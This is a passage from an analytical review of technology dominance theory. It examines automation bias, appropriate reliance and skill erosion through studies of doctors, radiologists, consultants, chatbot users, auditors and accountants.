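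An explanation can help someone reject bad advice only if it reveals the mistake. In *Critical or Compliant?*, people noticed contradictions and invented details in an AI's explanation far more often than missing steps. A contradiction is visible in the text, but a reader has to know the subject to notice a missing step, which gives experts an advantage. This suggests that an explanation should list the facts a system did not consider as well as those it did. If the software had shown that it had no information about the reviewer's independence, the senior at the appliance company would have known what to ask.

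The user also has to read the explanation. In Jensen and colleagues' experiment, law enforcement officers often didn't do so when the program's output differed from their own judgment. Sutton and colleagues suggest providing explanations automatically, which might help.

A rule-based program can explain its answer by listing the rules it applied, but a generative AI chatbot can write a persuasive justification that does not describe how it reached its answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent, confident language makes people more likely to accept wrong advice, but found no study that had tested this directly. If fluent language does have this effect, a well-written explanation could increase *b* as much as *g*, even among experts.

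### Doctors who gave up correct prescriptions

Goddard (2012), in *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, tested what professionals do when some of a system's advice is wrong. Twenty-six British general practitioners each read 20 simulated cases online and chose a treatment. They then saw advice from a simulated system, which was correct in 70% of the cases, and could change their answer. The task was prescribing, although Sutton and colleagues, who cite this work from a 2014 article by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, describe it as diagnosis.

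In 27 of the 520 cases, or 5.2%, a doctor replaced a correct prescription with a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. Fifteen of the 26 doctors did this at least once. But doctors also corrected 68 wrong prescriptions, so the share of correct prescriptions rose from 50.4% to 58.3%.

The 5.2% figure understates how easily bad advice swayed the doctors, because they could make this error only when the advice was wrong and they had started with the right answer, which was not true of most cases. Goddard assigned wrong advice at random to 156 cases, and doctors were right about half the time without help, so there were probably about 79 cases in which the error was possible. Doctors gave up the correct answer in roughly 34% of them. By the same reasoning, doctors who had started with a wrong prescription received correct advice about 181 times, and they accepted it roughly 38% of the time. They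 could hardly distinguish good advice from bad, a conclusion that Goddard also reached by a different calculation.

Goddard suggests that people may be unable to tell the difference when they see only the advice. When Goddard asked the doctors what mattered in the design of such systems, the most common answer was that a system should give its reasons.

Distrusting the system did not fully protect them either. Four doctors said they found the simulator unreliable, but each changed two to four answers after seeing its advice, and two of them gave up at least one correct prescription.

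Sutton and colleagues write that the more experienced doctors were less affected. Doctors with more years of practice did change their answers less often overall (a correlation of −0.61). They also made fewer changes from right to wrong, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). With only 27 such changes, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

Experience was also a poor measure of expertise in this study, since years of practice had no significant correlation with the number of correct prescriptions before or after the advice. The experienced doctors may have changed their minds less out of habit rather than because they knew more.

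The study is therefore not a good test of proposition 6, even though its participants were professionals. On their own, the doctors were right in about 50% of cases, while the system was right in 70%, so their expertise did not match the system's. Their decisions improved mainly because the advice was better than their own judgement. If they had been right 70% of the time but had still accepted good and bad advice at the same rates as in the study, they would have gained at most about one percentage point. The system was also not collaborative, because the doctors could only keep or change their answers after seeing its advice.

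### Experienced radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that gives clearer evidence about experience. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that they believed a new AI product had produced. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

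| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave more than twice as many correct ratings as the inexperienced ones, but still misrated more than half of the images. This result fits TTD's view that novices are at greater risk, but fits less well with the idea that experts weigh each piece of advice and keep control of the decision.

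The table includes no ratings made without suggestions, so we cannot tell whether the experts gained or lost overall. Real products may also be wrong less often than the simulated one. Radiologists would then have fewer errors to catch, but they would also see longer runs of correct suggestions, which encourage complacency.

Language models may have similar effects. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 review, cites a randomized study in which physicians who used an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses.

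### Who has tested proposition 6

Sutton and colleagues support proposition 6 with the insolvency experiments and a 2002 study of tax software by Masselli and colleagues. In the tax software study, experienced people made better decisions when the program helped them identify audit risks. TheorizeIt also lists Noga and Arnold's tax study as a test of the proposition. Arnold co-wrote all four studies, and Sutton co-wrote three.

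The results are still worth considering, since few other researchers had a working expert system and access to partners in accounting firms. But the same people proposed the theory, chose the tasks and decided who counted as an expert, and other researchers have found less benefit. The officers in Jensen and colleagues' experiment benefited no more than the students, and the aid in Jean-Lin Seow's study harmed the directors' judgements of fraud risk.

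Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that recent results for proposition 6 are more questionable, and suggest that the systems in these studies were not collaborative. They may be right, since a simulator that shows a single recommendation is far from an electronic colleague. But researchers could explain away any bad result by deciding afterwards that the system was not collaborative enough. To avoid this, they could define collaboration in advance and build two equally accurate versions of one system, only one of which lets experts question and correct it. Equally skilled experts would each use one version, and both versions would give some wrong advice. If the theory is right, experts with the collaborative version should accept more of the good advice and reject more of the bad advice.

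### Letting experts step out

Experts do not need to discuss every routine case with a system. Some researchers, including Parasuraman and Wickens in 2008, have therefore recommended adaptive designs, which let users choose when to take part in a decision and when to leave it to the system. For example, a senior auditor with sixty clients could let the software handle the forty simplest and have more time for the rest.

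TTD2 predicts that such designs may help at first, but that experts will gradually stop taking part. Each time the software does well alone, they become more comfortable leaving it to work, especially when they are short of time or have other tasks waiting. The theory also predicts that as experts lose practice, they will become more like novices and vulnerable to the same errors.

This can happen even if the senior makes a sensible choice every time. Suppose 2% of the software's recommendations are wrong, the senior would notice 80% of these errors by checking, and each unnoticed error loses the firm 40 hours. Checking a recommendation saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 40 = 0.64 hours, so a half-hour check is just worthwhile. Now suppose the senior skips most checks during a busy year, and lack of practice reduces the chance of noticing an error to 50%. A check then saves only 0.4 hours,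 which is less than it takes, so the senior has a good reason not to start checking again even after the busy year ends.

Choosing which cases to leave to the system is also hard, because the expert depends on the system's own information to decide which ones are routine. The appliance company would probably have been among the forty simple clients, since its file showed an independent reviewer and an effective control. The senior discovered the problem only by visiting the company and asking a question.

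The evidence for this part of TTD2 is indirect. Sutton and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Sauer and Chavaillaz, which found that even fairly short breaks from a task left people less confident and less prepared to make decisions. This supports the claim that breaks are harmful, but gives less support to the claim that experts will choose longer and longer ones. Researchers could test the second claim by using a firm's records to compare how often the same experts step in during their first month with an adaptive system and two years later.

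A firm could limit the danger by having its experts decide some randomly chosen cases before they see the software's recommendation. This would keep the experts in practice and show how often they make mistakes that the software would catch, and vice versa. It would also take extra time on many cases in which the software was right, and a manager would find that time harder to justify as the software improved.

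## When the system is more accurate than its user

Suppose a senior auditor at the audit firm assessed 100 clients with the software's advice. The software was right about 80 of them. The senior followed it for 82 clients and overrode it for 18. Eight of the overrides corrected a wrong assessment, and ten replaced a right assessment with a wrong one. The senior therefore ended with 78 correct assessments, two fewer than if they had accepted every recommendation.

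TTD has no term for this problem because it measures how much people rely on a system, not whether they are right to do so. The senior accepted 82% of the recommendations and overrode 18. A colleague with the same acceptance rate could finish with 98 correct assessments if all 18 overrides were of wrong recommendations, or with 62 if all 18 were of right ones. A study that recorded only acceptance rates could not distinguish either result from the senior's.

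### Appropriate reliance

*Appropriate reliance* means following a system when its advice is right and rejecting it when its advice is wrong. Measured by outcome, over-reliance is following wrong advice and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. The senior's 100 decisions divide as follows:

| | Software right (80 clients) | Software wrong (20 clients) |
|---|---|---|
| Senior follows | 70, appropriate | 12, over-reliance |
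| Senior overrides | 10, under-reliance | 8, appropriate |

These counts are stricter than the narrower definition of over-reliance, which covers only errors the user could have known about or found out. Some of the 12 clients, for example, may have forged their records so well that no auditor would have noticed. The counts can also be too generous, because a senior who accepted everything unread would get credit for 80 appropriate decisions without judging any of them. Outcomes are therefore a better guide to a long series of decisions than to a single one.

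Whether overriding helps depends on the accuracy of the system as well as the skill of the user. If *A* is the system's accuracy, *r* the share of its wrong answers that the user corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that the user spoils, then

*final accuracy = A × (1 − s) + (1 − A) × r*

The user improves on the system only if *r / s* is greater than *A / (1 − A)*, where *r* is the share of the system's wrong answers that the user corrects, *s* is the share of its right answers that the user spoils, and *A* is the system's accuracy. With software that is right 80% of the time, the ratio has to be above 4. The senior corrected 8 of 20 wrong answers (40%) and spoiled 10 of 80 right ones (12.5%), a ratio of 3.2.

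With the same two rates, the senior would raise one program's accuracy from 60% to 68.5%, but lower another's from 95% to about 85%. The senior is equally good at telling right advice from wrong in both cases, but the better program gives fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to override by mistake. Users may, however, override a program less often once they learn how good it is.

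A firm might still prefer the senior's 78 correct assessments to the software's 80, because some errors waste more time than others. Suppose each of the eight corrections caught a weak control that would have taken the firm 40 extra hours of work later, while each of the ten mistakes led to four hours of needless testing. The overrides then saved 320 hours and added 40.

### The least skilled workers gained most

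Proposition 5 predicts that a user who knows less than the system is more likely to make a poor decision. Economists have since studied a workplace where such users benefited most.

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages, comparing agents who already had the assistant with those still waiting for it. Agents could ignore the assistant's suggestions. Access raised the number of issues agents resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and did better work, while the most experienced and skilled became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. An online summary, *Brynjolfsson, Li & Raymond — Generative AI at Work* (2026), puts the productivity gain at about 30% for the least skilled and close to zero for the most skilled.

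This result does not contradict Proposition 5, which compares novices with more experienced users, not with novices who have no system. Like Noga and Arnold's tax study, it contradicts only the stronger claim that novices are better off without a system.

The theory predicts harm because users may give the system poor inputs and fail to notice bad advice. These reasons may also apply less to customer support than to auditing. In a support chat, the customer describes the problem and often reports within minutes whether the suggested solution worked. The junior auditor at the appliance company had to supply the facts, and nobody complained when the software rated a weak control as effective.

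The slight decline among the best agents is harder to reconcile with the theory. In a 2023 version of the paper, the researchers offered suggestive evidence that the assistant spread the practices of the most able workers. If so, the best agents' expertise matched the system's, and proposition 6 predicts that relying on it would improve their decisions. The study tests this only indirectly, because it measured the effect of having access to the assistant, not of relying on it more. But the best agents may have little to learn from a system that has learned from them, and reading its suggestions still takes some of their attention.

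### Consultants and a convincing wrong answer

According to an online summary, *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 professionals at the Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with the AI model GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. They included a task that they expected GPT-4 to get wrong.

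Some consultants developed and marketed a new product, which involved 18 tasks that suited the model. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of about 40% higher quality. Other consultants had to solve a business problem by combining a spreadsheet with interview notes. Without AI, 84.5% reached the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI.

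Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, wrote in the newsletter One Useful Thing that the team had struggled to find a task at which skilled people would consistently beat the model. They chose one that exploited the model's blind spots, so that its answer would be wrong but convincing. Assuming the model helped nobody who would have failed alone, it misled about 16% of the consultants in one group who would otherwise have been right, and 29% in the other, so most of them still answered correctly.

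Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, so the experiment is now more useful as evidence of how professionals respond to a wrong answer than of what AI cannot do. It also illustrates a persistent problem, which is that a task's difficulty for a person is a poor guide to whether the system will get it right. Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe the limit of AI's abilities as "jagged" because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. A consultant who has just seen the model do excellent work on a product launch has no obvious reason to distrust it on the spreadsheet. This matters for TTD because, in that theory, how complex a task seems to an expert helps determine whether they rely on the system.

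### Is proposition 5 refuted?

The customer-support result and the consultant result are compatible if less expert users are at greater risk mainly when the system is wrong. The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues fits this version of proposition 5, because the radiologists' experience made a large difference only when the suggestions were wrong.

Limiting the proposition this way changes its implications for a firm. Suppose a novice would be right about 50 of 100 clients alone and always follows software that is right about 90. If the two make their errors independently, the software corrects 45 of the novice's mistakes and introduces five new ones. An investigator who looked only at those five would conclude that the software harms novices, although it raised the number of correct assessments from 50 to 90. But the five might include a fraud that ruins a client's investors, and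 proposition 5 does not distinguish between errors by severity.

The consultant experiment also raises a problem that the limited version does not solve. The consultants were more expert than the model on the business problem, since they did better than it, but its advice still harmed them. The same model was ahead on another task, so researchers have to decide which side is more expert separately for each task. They can do this with an answer key, but a professional who meets a new kind of case usually cannot tell which side is more expert.

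### Cognitive surrender

Experimenters can more easily measure how much wrong advice harms people and how much right advice helps them when they control which advice people get. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did this with questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

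In the first study, 359 people each answered seven such questions. The experimenters gave 238 of them a chatbot based on GPT-4o and gave the other 121 no chatbot. They had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short justification.

| Group and advice available | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
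| Chatbot, instructed to be right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot, instructed to be wrong | 31.5% |

The 31.5% should be compared with the accuracy of the group without a chatbot. Relative to that group, access to bad advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points and access to good advice raised it by about 25. If people behaved the same way whatever the mix of good and bad advice, those with a chatbot that was right only 36% of the time would do as well as people without one, since 0.36 × 71.0 + 0.64 × 31.5 is about 45.8. With a more accurate chatbot, they would do better on average, even if they seldom checked it.

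These figures include the nearly half of questions for which people never opened the chatbot. When people did consult it, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, and their confidence did not fall significantly as they received more wrong answers.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern *cognitive surrender*, in which a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of their own intuition and reasoning. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which a person hands over part of a task, such as a calculation, but keeps thinking about the problem. Cognitive surrender is close to technology dominance.

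But the rate at which people followed wrong advice overstates the chatbot's influence. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give on their own, and more than half the answers in the group without a chatbot were wrong. Someone who had already thought "ten cents" before the chatbot gave the same answer counts as following it, although the chatbot didn't change their answer. Others may have read the justification carefully and found it persuasive. The 14-point drop is better evidence of harm because it compares people with and without access.

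The wrong answers agreed with the user's first impression, so they also resemble the congruent but mistaken software that misled the senior auditor. An AI whose mistakes looked strange might mislead fewer people.

#### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In a second study, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds for each question. On a question without the chatbot, they were right 32.6% of the time, compared with 46.9% for people with no time limit. People under time pressure who consulted the chatbot at least twice were right 71.3% of the time when it was accurate and 12.1% when it was wrong. They chose to consult it, so they may have differed in ability from those who didn't. Still, the results suggest why a hurried professional might value a reliable system so highly, and that its failure could hurt them badly.

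The third study tested a remedy on 450 people. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They relied on the advice more appropriately than the control group did, rejecting wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0%, and following correct advice slightly more often.

Yet pay and feedback also made people better at the questions they answered alone, which changes how much of the harm the remedy seems to have removed:

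| Group | Correct without chatbot | Correct with wrong advice | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 42.4% | 30.7% | 28% |
| Pay and feedback | 64.2% | 45.5% | 29% |

Bad advice hurt the motivated group as much as the control group, relative to how well each did alone. The estimates without the chatbot are rough, because each person answered only one question without it. But they suggest that pay and feedback helped largely by making people think harder in general, and did little specifically to protect them from the chatbot's bad advice.

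The override rates also show how accurate a system must be before people would do better to accept all its answers. In the first study, people who consulted the chatbot rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones, a ratio of about 2.8. By the earlier formula, they can improve on a system only if it is right less than about 73% of the time. With pay and feedback, the ratio was about 5.4 and the limit was 84%. Both limits are upper bounds, because someone who rejects a wrong answer may replace it with another wrong one.

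The participants were solving puzzles outside their work, and experts in their own field might do better. Some results support the limited version of proposition 5. In the first study, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong advice, and people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it. However, intelligence is not the same as task expertise, and in the second study it did not predict how often people followed the chatbot.

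Shaw and Nave argue that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best choice, so they do not consider cognitive surrender irrational in itself. Interviewed for *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Shaw recommends that people who want to protect their skills form their own answer first and then use the AI to challenge it. This advice is sound for someone who only wants the most accurate answer, as long as they can tell when the AI is wrong.

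### Why combinations did worse than the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that people often fail to improve on a good system. The review combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone.

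The results depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. According to a summary by MIT Sloan, the business school where Malone works, combinations were most promising for creating content and for tasks at which people outperformed the AI. When the AI was better, giving people the final decision tended to make the results worse. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) describes one example, detecting fake reviews, in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time.

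One explanation comes from the inequality for overrides. The more accurate an AI is, the better its users must be at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and users who are worse at the task probably find this harder.

The review's standard is also stricter than proposition 6, under which reliance only has to improve the decisions of a user whose expertise matches the system's. If the senior auditor in the example could assess 65 clients correctly alone, the 78 correct assessments are 13 more than the senior's own and two fewer than the software's. The gain of 13 would matter to a firm deciding whether to buy the software, while the loss of two would matter to a firm that already has it and wants to know what the senior adds.

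The review covers studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, according to its abstract, reproduced by The Living Library. GPT-4 came out only in March 2023, so nearly all the experiments must have used older systems, and the results are now a historical baseline. AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, and human-AI combinations did badly on tasks where AI was better than people. However, professionals now use generative AI for a lot of drafting, and combinations did well at creating content.

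In medicine, the accuracy of AI relative to doctors has changed quickly. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a study in which an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians. David Reich, the chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System, who was not involved in the study, told TechSpot that the open question was how to introduce the technology in ways that improve care. Comparing AI with doctors cannot answer that question because it does not measure how doctors use the AI's advice.

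### What the Microsoft study compared

In October 2026 Microsoft published a larger comparison in *Science*, announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Its system, MAI-DxO, works through a case in steps. Existing medical AI typically examines all the symptoms and test results at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

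Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) described the design in an earlier version of the work, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulations. Each begins with two or three sentences about a patient. A doctor or an AI can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case reveals a finding only when asked for it. Another model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counts as correct because the patient's treatment would remain largely unchanged.

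MAI-DxO has one language model play five members of a medical panel. One ranks the most likely diseases, another chooses tests that would distinguish between them, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. A fourth monitors the cost, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency.

In the published study, the system diagnosed 83% of these cases correctly, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026). General physicians diagnosed 22% correctly without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On data from emergency admissions to American hospitals, the system was right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for physicians.

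iNews24 also passes on an objection from the technology site TechCrunch, that specialists or teams would normally handle cases as hard as those from the journal. Since TTD defines expertise by the task, the general physicians may have been close to novices on these cases, and the 83% and 36% do not show that the system outperforms the relevant experts. The objection has less force for the emergency cases, which are more typical of hospital work.

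The simulations also leave out one of the two dangers behind proposition 5, that the user may give the system wrong information. The model that answers the system's questions has the whole file and gives accurate findings. In a hospital, a junior doctor might miss an enlarged spleen and report that the abdomen is normal. A system that asks good questions can reduce this problem, and might have asked the junior auditor whom the independent reviewer reports to, but it still depends on somebody to notice the right answer.

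### What can "matched expertise" mean?

Proposition 6 assumes that user and system can be equally expert, and the theory's ideal of an electronic colleague depends on this. If matched expertise means equal accuracy, the physicians in the Microsoft study are not matched with the system. Proposition 5 would then apply to them, which would put experienced doctors in the position the theory reserves for novices. As systems improve, fewer professionals would meet the condition for proposition 6.

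A match may also require only different knowledge, so that a less accurate doctor can still be right where the system is wrong. Suppose the physicians were also 36% accurate on the cases that the system gets wrong. They would know the right answer in about 6 of the 17 cases per hundred that it misses. Someone who always knew whether to believe the doctor or the system could then reach 89% accuracy. But if the doctor corrected all six errors and also rejected more than about 7% of the system's 83 right answers, the patients would be better off with the system alone.

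The true figure could be higher or lower than six. The cases the system gets wrong may also be the hardest for doctors, who would then correct fewer of its errors. But doctors at the bedside may also notice things that are never entered into the system, and so correct more. The true figure can't be determined from the study's published averages, but it could be from a table showing which cases the doctors and the system each got right.

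Matched expertise could also mean the ability to check an answer, which is often easier than finding it. A physician who would never have thought of a rare disease may know which blood test confirms it once the system suggests it. A senior auditor who would not have spotted a suspicious pattern of deliveries can call the supplier once the system flags it. Neither has to be as accurate as the system, as long as the check is reliable and they know when to make it.

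This last meaning seems the most useful, though it comes close to making proposition 6 true by definition. If "matched" users are those who can tell good advice from bad, we would expect them to benefit from advice. Researchers could avoid this circularity by measuring the ability beforehand. They could ask experts to judge a set of the system's past answers, half of them wrong, and then test whether the experts who did best also made the best decisions with the system on new cases. They would also need to test whether this ability predicts the quality of those decisions better than the experts' accuracy alone, which is closer to what Arnold and Sutton originally had in mind.

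Microsoft has begun a clinical study of real patients in emergency and hospital care with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. If the doctors record a diagnosis before they see the system's, the hospital could count how often each corrects the other and whether the doctors' overrides help. Patients' later test results would often show who was right. The same count would be much harder for an audit firm, because a client's controls can be weak for years before anything reveals it.

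## How long use affects skill

Proposition 7 predicts that continued use of an intelligent system goes with deskilling in the field where it is used. The junior auditor at the appliance company, for example, accepted the software's rating because they could not see what was wrong with it. In ten years, the firm may rely on the same person, as a senior, to catch such mistakes, but continued use of the software may have left them less able to do so.

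According to Sutton and colleagues, experts may lose a skill because they no longer practice it, and novices may never build it because the system does the work through which people used to learn it.

Both routes require a comparison with people who do not use the system. If everybody takes the tests without help, the effect of a system on skill is

*effect = (users' later score − users' first score) − (non-users' later score − non-users' first score)*

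If senior auditors who use the software fell from 80 points to 70 while seniors without it stayed at 80, the effect would be −10, and the seniors using it would have lost skill. If juniors with the software rose from 40 to 55 while juniors without it rose from 40 to 70, the effect would be −15, even though the juniors with the software had improved. A firm that tested only its own juniors would see that improvement but not that they had learned less than juniors without the software.

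Low scores can have causes other than lost skill. A person who still has a skill may not bother to use it, and a bonus or pressure from a manager could then raise the score. Sutton and colleagues (2018) also count doctors' falling confidence in their own diagnoses as a deskilling effect, but a less confident doctor may diagnose just as well.

Giving up a skill can also be sensible. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, give the example of drivers who no longer change gears by hand. Keeping up an obsolete skill takes time from more useful ones. The researchers see a problem when people remain accountable for a task they no longer understand. By this standard, an auditor can safely forget how to add up long columns of figures, but not how to judge the controls on which they sign an opinion. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues prefer the term "skill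 erosion" because "deskilling" can also mean that employers deliberately divide up skilled jobs to hire cheaper workers, a meaning they trace to Braverman's work of 1974.

### Deep knowledge structures

An expert stands to lose mostly deep knowledge of how the parts of a problem are related. A *deep knowledge structure* is an organized set of these relationships in long-term memory, without the surface details of any particular case.

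The senior auditor's structure for inventory controls connects who holds the goods, who records them, who checks the records, and whether the checker depends on the person being checked. At the appliance company, the senior therefore asks who the independent reviewer is. In a hospital, the senior would worry about a pharmacist who orders the drugs, records the stock and supervises the person who counts it. A junior who knows only surface features, such as whether the stock is dishwashers or morphine, might not see that the two places have the same problem.

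People build these structures by working through many cases, and given enough time they can do so without trying to learn. Sutton and colleagues argue that this unintended learning becomes less likely as tasks grow more complex, so novices depend more on training, mentors and thinking about how they solve problems.

### Four ways a system could reduce skill

A *skill lay-off* is a period in which a person does not use a skill because the system does the work. TTD2 predicts that the more a system allows lay-offs, the more expertise experts lose. Full automation forces lay-offs on everyone, whereas experts using an adaptive design can choose whether to take them.

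A second mechanism affects novices. TTD2 predicts that the more a system lets novices concentrate on output, the poorer their knowledge structures will be. A junior who spends an hour finding out why independent review matters learns more than a colleague who only completes the system's screens, but finishes the file late. Firms want finished files and do not reward staff for knowledge that the immediate task does not require.

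A third concern is that, according to TTD2, experienced users are at greater risk of losing skill if they cannot see how a system uses information, and the risk is greatest with AI that nobody can explain. A senior who sees the software's reasons has to recall their own to compare the two, which is a form of practice. A system that shows only a conclusion, such as "effective", gives them no reasons to compare. However, Sutton and colleagues also say that experts rely less on systems they cannot understand, and a senior who distrusts an opaque program and does the work by hand stays in practice. Opacity might therefore preserve skill where experts are free to ignore a system and reduce it where their firm makes them follow it. Sutton and colleagues do not consider which effect is stronger.

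The fourth mechanism is the division of work among so many people and tools that nobody learns the whole task. Sutton and colleagues call the result a distributed knowledge environment. In a large audit, one program might match deliveries to invoices, an office abroad might check the count sheets, a valuation specialist might price the old stock, and a junior might fill in the screens about controls. Each could do their part correctly and still miss a warning sign that appears only when the parts are combined, such as deliveries that cluster before each count at a warehouse whose manager earns a bonus on stock levels. Auditors who used to do all four jobs had a chance to learn that connection, which a junior who does only one of them is unlikely to get even after many years.

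### Tests with accountants and auditors

In *Use of knowledge management systems*, McCall, Arnold and Sutton (2008) compared two ways of learning a task. According to Sutton and colleagues, one group of management accountants learned with a computerized system that made information easy to find, while another searched printed materials. The first group did better on projects during the training, but when the researchers tested both groups without any materials several weeks later, it remembered significantly less and performed worse.

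Bauer, Nofer and colleagues (2022) summarize the same experiment differently in *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support*. They write that the system did not impede users' learning of facts and rules, and that it led them to develop different knowledge. If that is right, the study shows a shift in skills rather than a failure to learn. There is some reason to prefer the first summary, because Arnold and Sutton wrote it and also ran the experiment. Under either summary, the study concerns only the novices' route, because it compared two ways of acquiring knowledge.

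Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008), in *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users*, asked auditors from three international firms to list a client's business risks without the firm software they had used for years. The auditors had about six years of experience on average, according to Arnold, Collier and colleagues (2018), in *Can Knowledge Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?*. Those whose firms used more restrictive software did significantly worse. Dowling and Leech (2007), in *Audit support systems and decision aids*, had defined restrictiveness by combining how far a system limits its users with how far a firm structures its audits.

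Dowling and colleagues call their study exploratory and describe the result as an association. The auditors may have differed before they used the software. One firm may recruit stronger graduates, train them for longer or give them more varied clients. At another, identifying business risks may be a manager's job, so its seniors get little practice whatever software they use. The causation could also be reversed, if a firm that doubts its staff's judgement chooses software that relies on it less.

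Testing more auditors would hardly help. The uncertainty in the average score for one type of software is roughly

*standard error ≈ √(F² / k + A² / n)*

where *F* is the usual difference between firms for unrelated reasons, *k* is the number of firms with that type of software, *A* is the usual difference between auditors in the same firm, and *n* is the number of auditors. If *F* is 5 points, *A* is 15 points and only one firm has the restrictive software, 100 auditors give a standard error of 5.2 points and 1,000 auditors give one of 5.0. Researchers would need more firms, or scores for the same auditors from before they began to use the software.

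Arnold and colleagues describe a similar but slightly more informative comparison by Stuart and Prawitt (2012). Auditors from a firm with highly formalized procedures did as well as those from a less formalized firm on two simple tasks, but significantly worse on two complex ones. This fits the idea that people who follow formal procedures learn the routine but not the deeper structure. The similar results on simple tasks also make it less likely that one firm simply had weaker staff, although weaker staff might do worse only on hard tasks. Because the study compared only two firms, unrelated differences between them are an even greater problem.

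Axelsen (2014) interviewed senior auditors for a dissertation at the University of Queensland. According to Sutton and colleagues, the auditors said that novices rising through the ranks knew less than their predecessors. The auditors worked with these juniors every day and could notice gaps that no test covered. But they were comparing them with their memories of an earlier generation, and experienced people in many occupations think newcomers know less than newcomers used to. They may also have noticed missing old skills more readily than new ones.

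### An accounting firm that lost a skill

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied accountants at a firm in Northern Europe who had relied on a program for seven years when management took it away, a situation that would be almost impossible to create in an experiment. When the researchers came to ask about automation in general, several experienced accountants said they were struggling with a task they had forgotten how to do. The researchers held 25 interviews with 16 people, including managers, two people from the company that made the program, and an expert at the national association of accounting firms.

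The task was accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings, machines and cars. A company spreads the cost of an asset over several years, which accountants call depreciation. In this country, the rules for a company's accounts and for its taxes differ considerably. A machine that cost €100,000 might lose €10,000 of its value in the accounts in the first year but €25,000 for tax. Somebody has to record the €15,000 difference and track it as it changes each year, and do the same for every asset. An error that goes unnoticed for several years is very hard to trace. Reports to the tax office were only one part of the automated work, although Sutton and colleagues describe it as tax planning and compliance.

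#### Seven years with the program

Until 2008 the firm's accountants did much of this by hand. The new program needed only the price of each asset and a depreciation method. It calculated the depreciation, tracked the differences and produced a report that looked like the official tax form. Its makers updated it whenever the law changed.

The program could also show the logic behind its calculations, and its makers offered training. As a further precaution, the firm appointed a "key user", an accountant who attended courses and taught the others.

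The precautions failed because the program worked so well. Errors became rare, and the tax office asked fewer questions. The accountants seldom opened the explanations. One recalled losing attention during internal training because the program already handled the content. The accountants began to submit reports without checking them, although they were legally responsible for them. When the tax office did ask something, another accountant pasted in the answer the program suggested.

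#### What happened without it

In 2015 management replaced the program with a general accounting system to simplify the firm's software. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to use spreadsheets. The key user disliked the decision and soon left.

Some months later, the tax office and clients asked why figures on the balance sheets did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the two kinds of depreciation. The old program had done this automatically, and one accountant said the staff had not known it was necessary. The firm had to call in consultants from the program's makers to reconstruct the figures. Another accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

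The accountants then relearned the work by studying the old program's manual and the tax rules, and by using past client records to work out how the program had made its calculations. Management made outside training compulsory, organized workshops and told staff to write manuals. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

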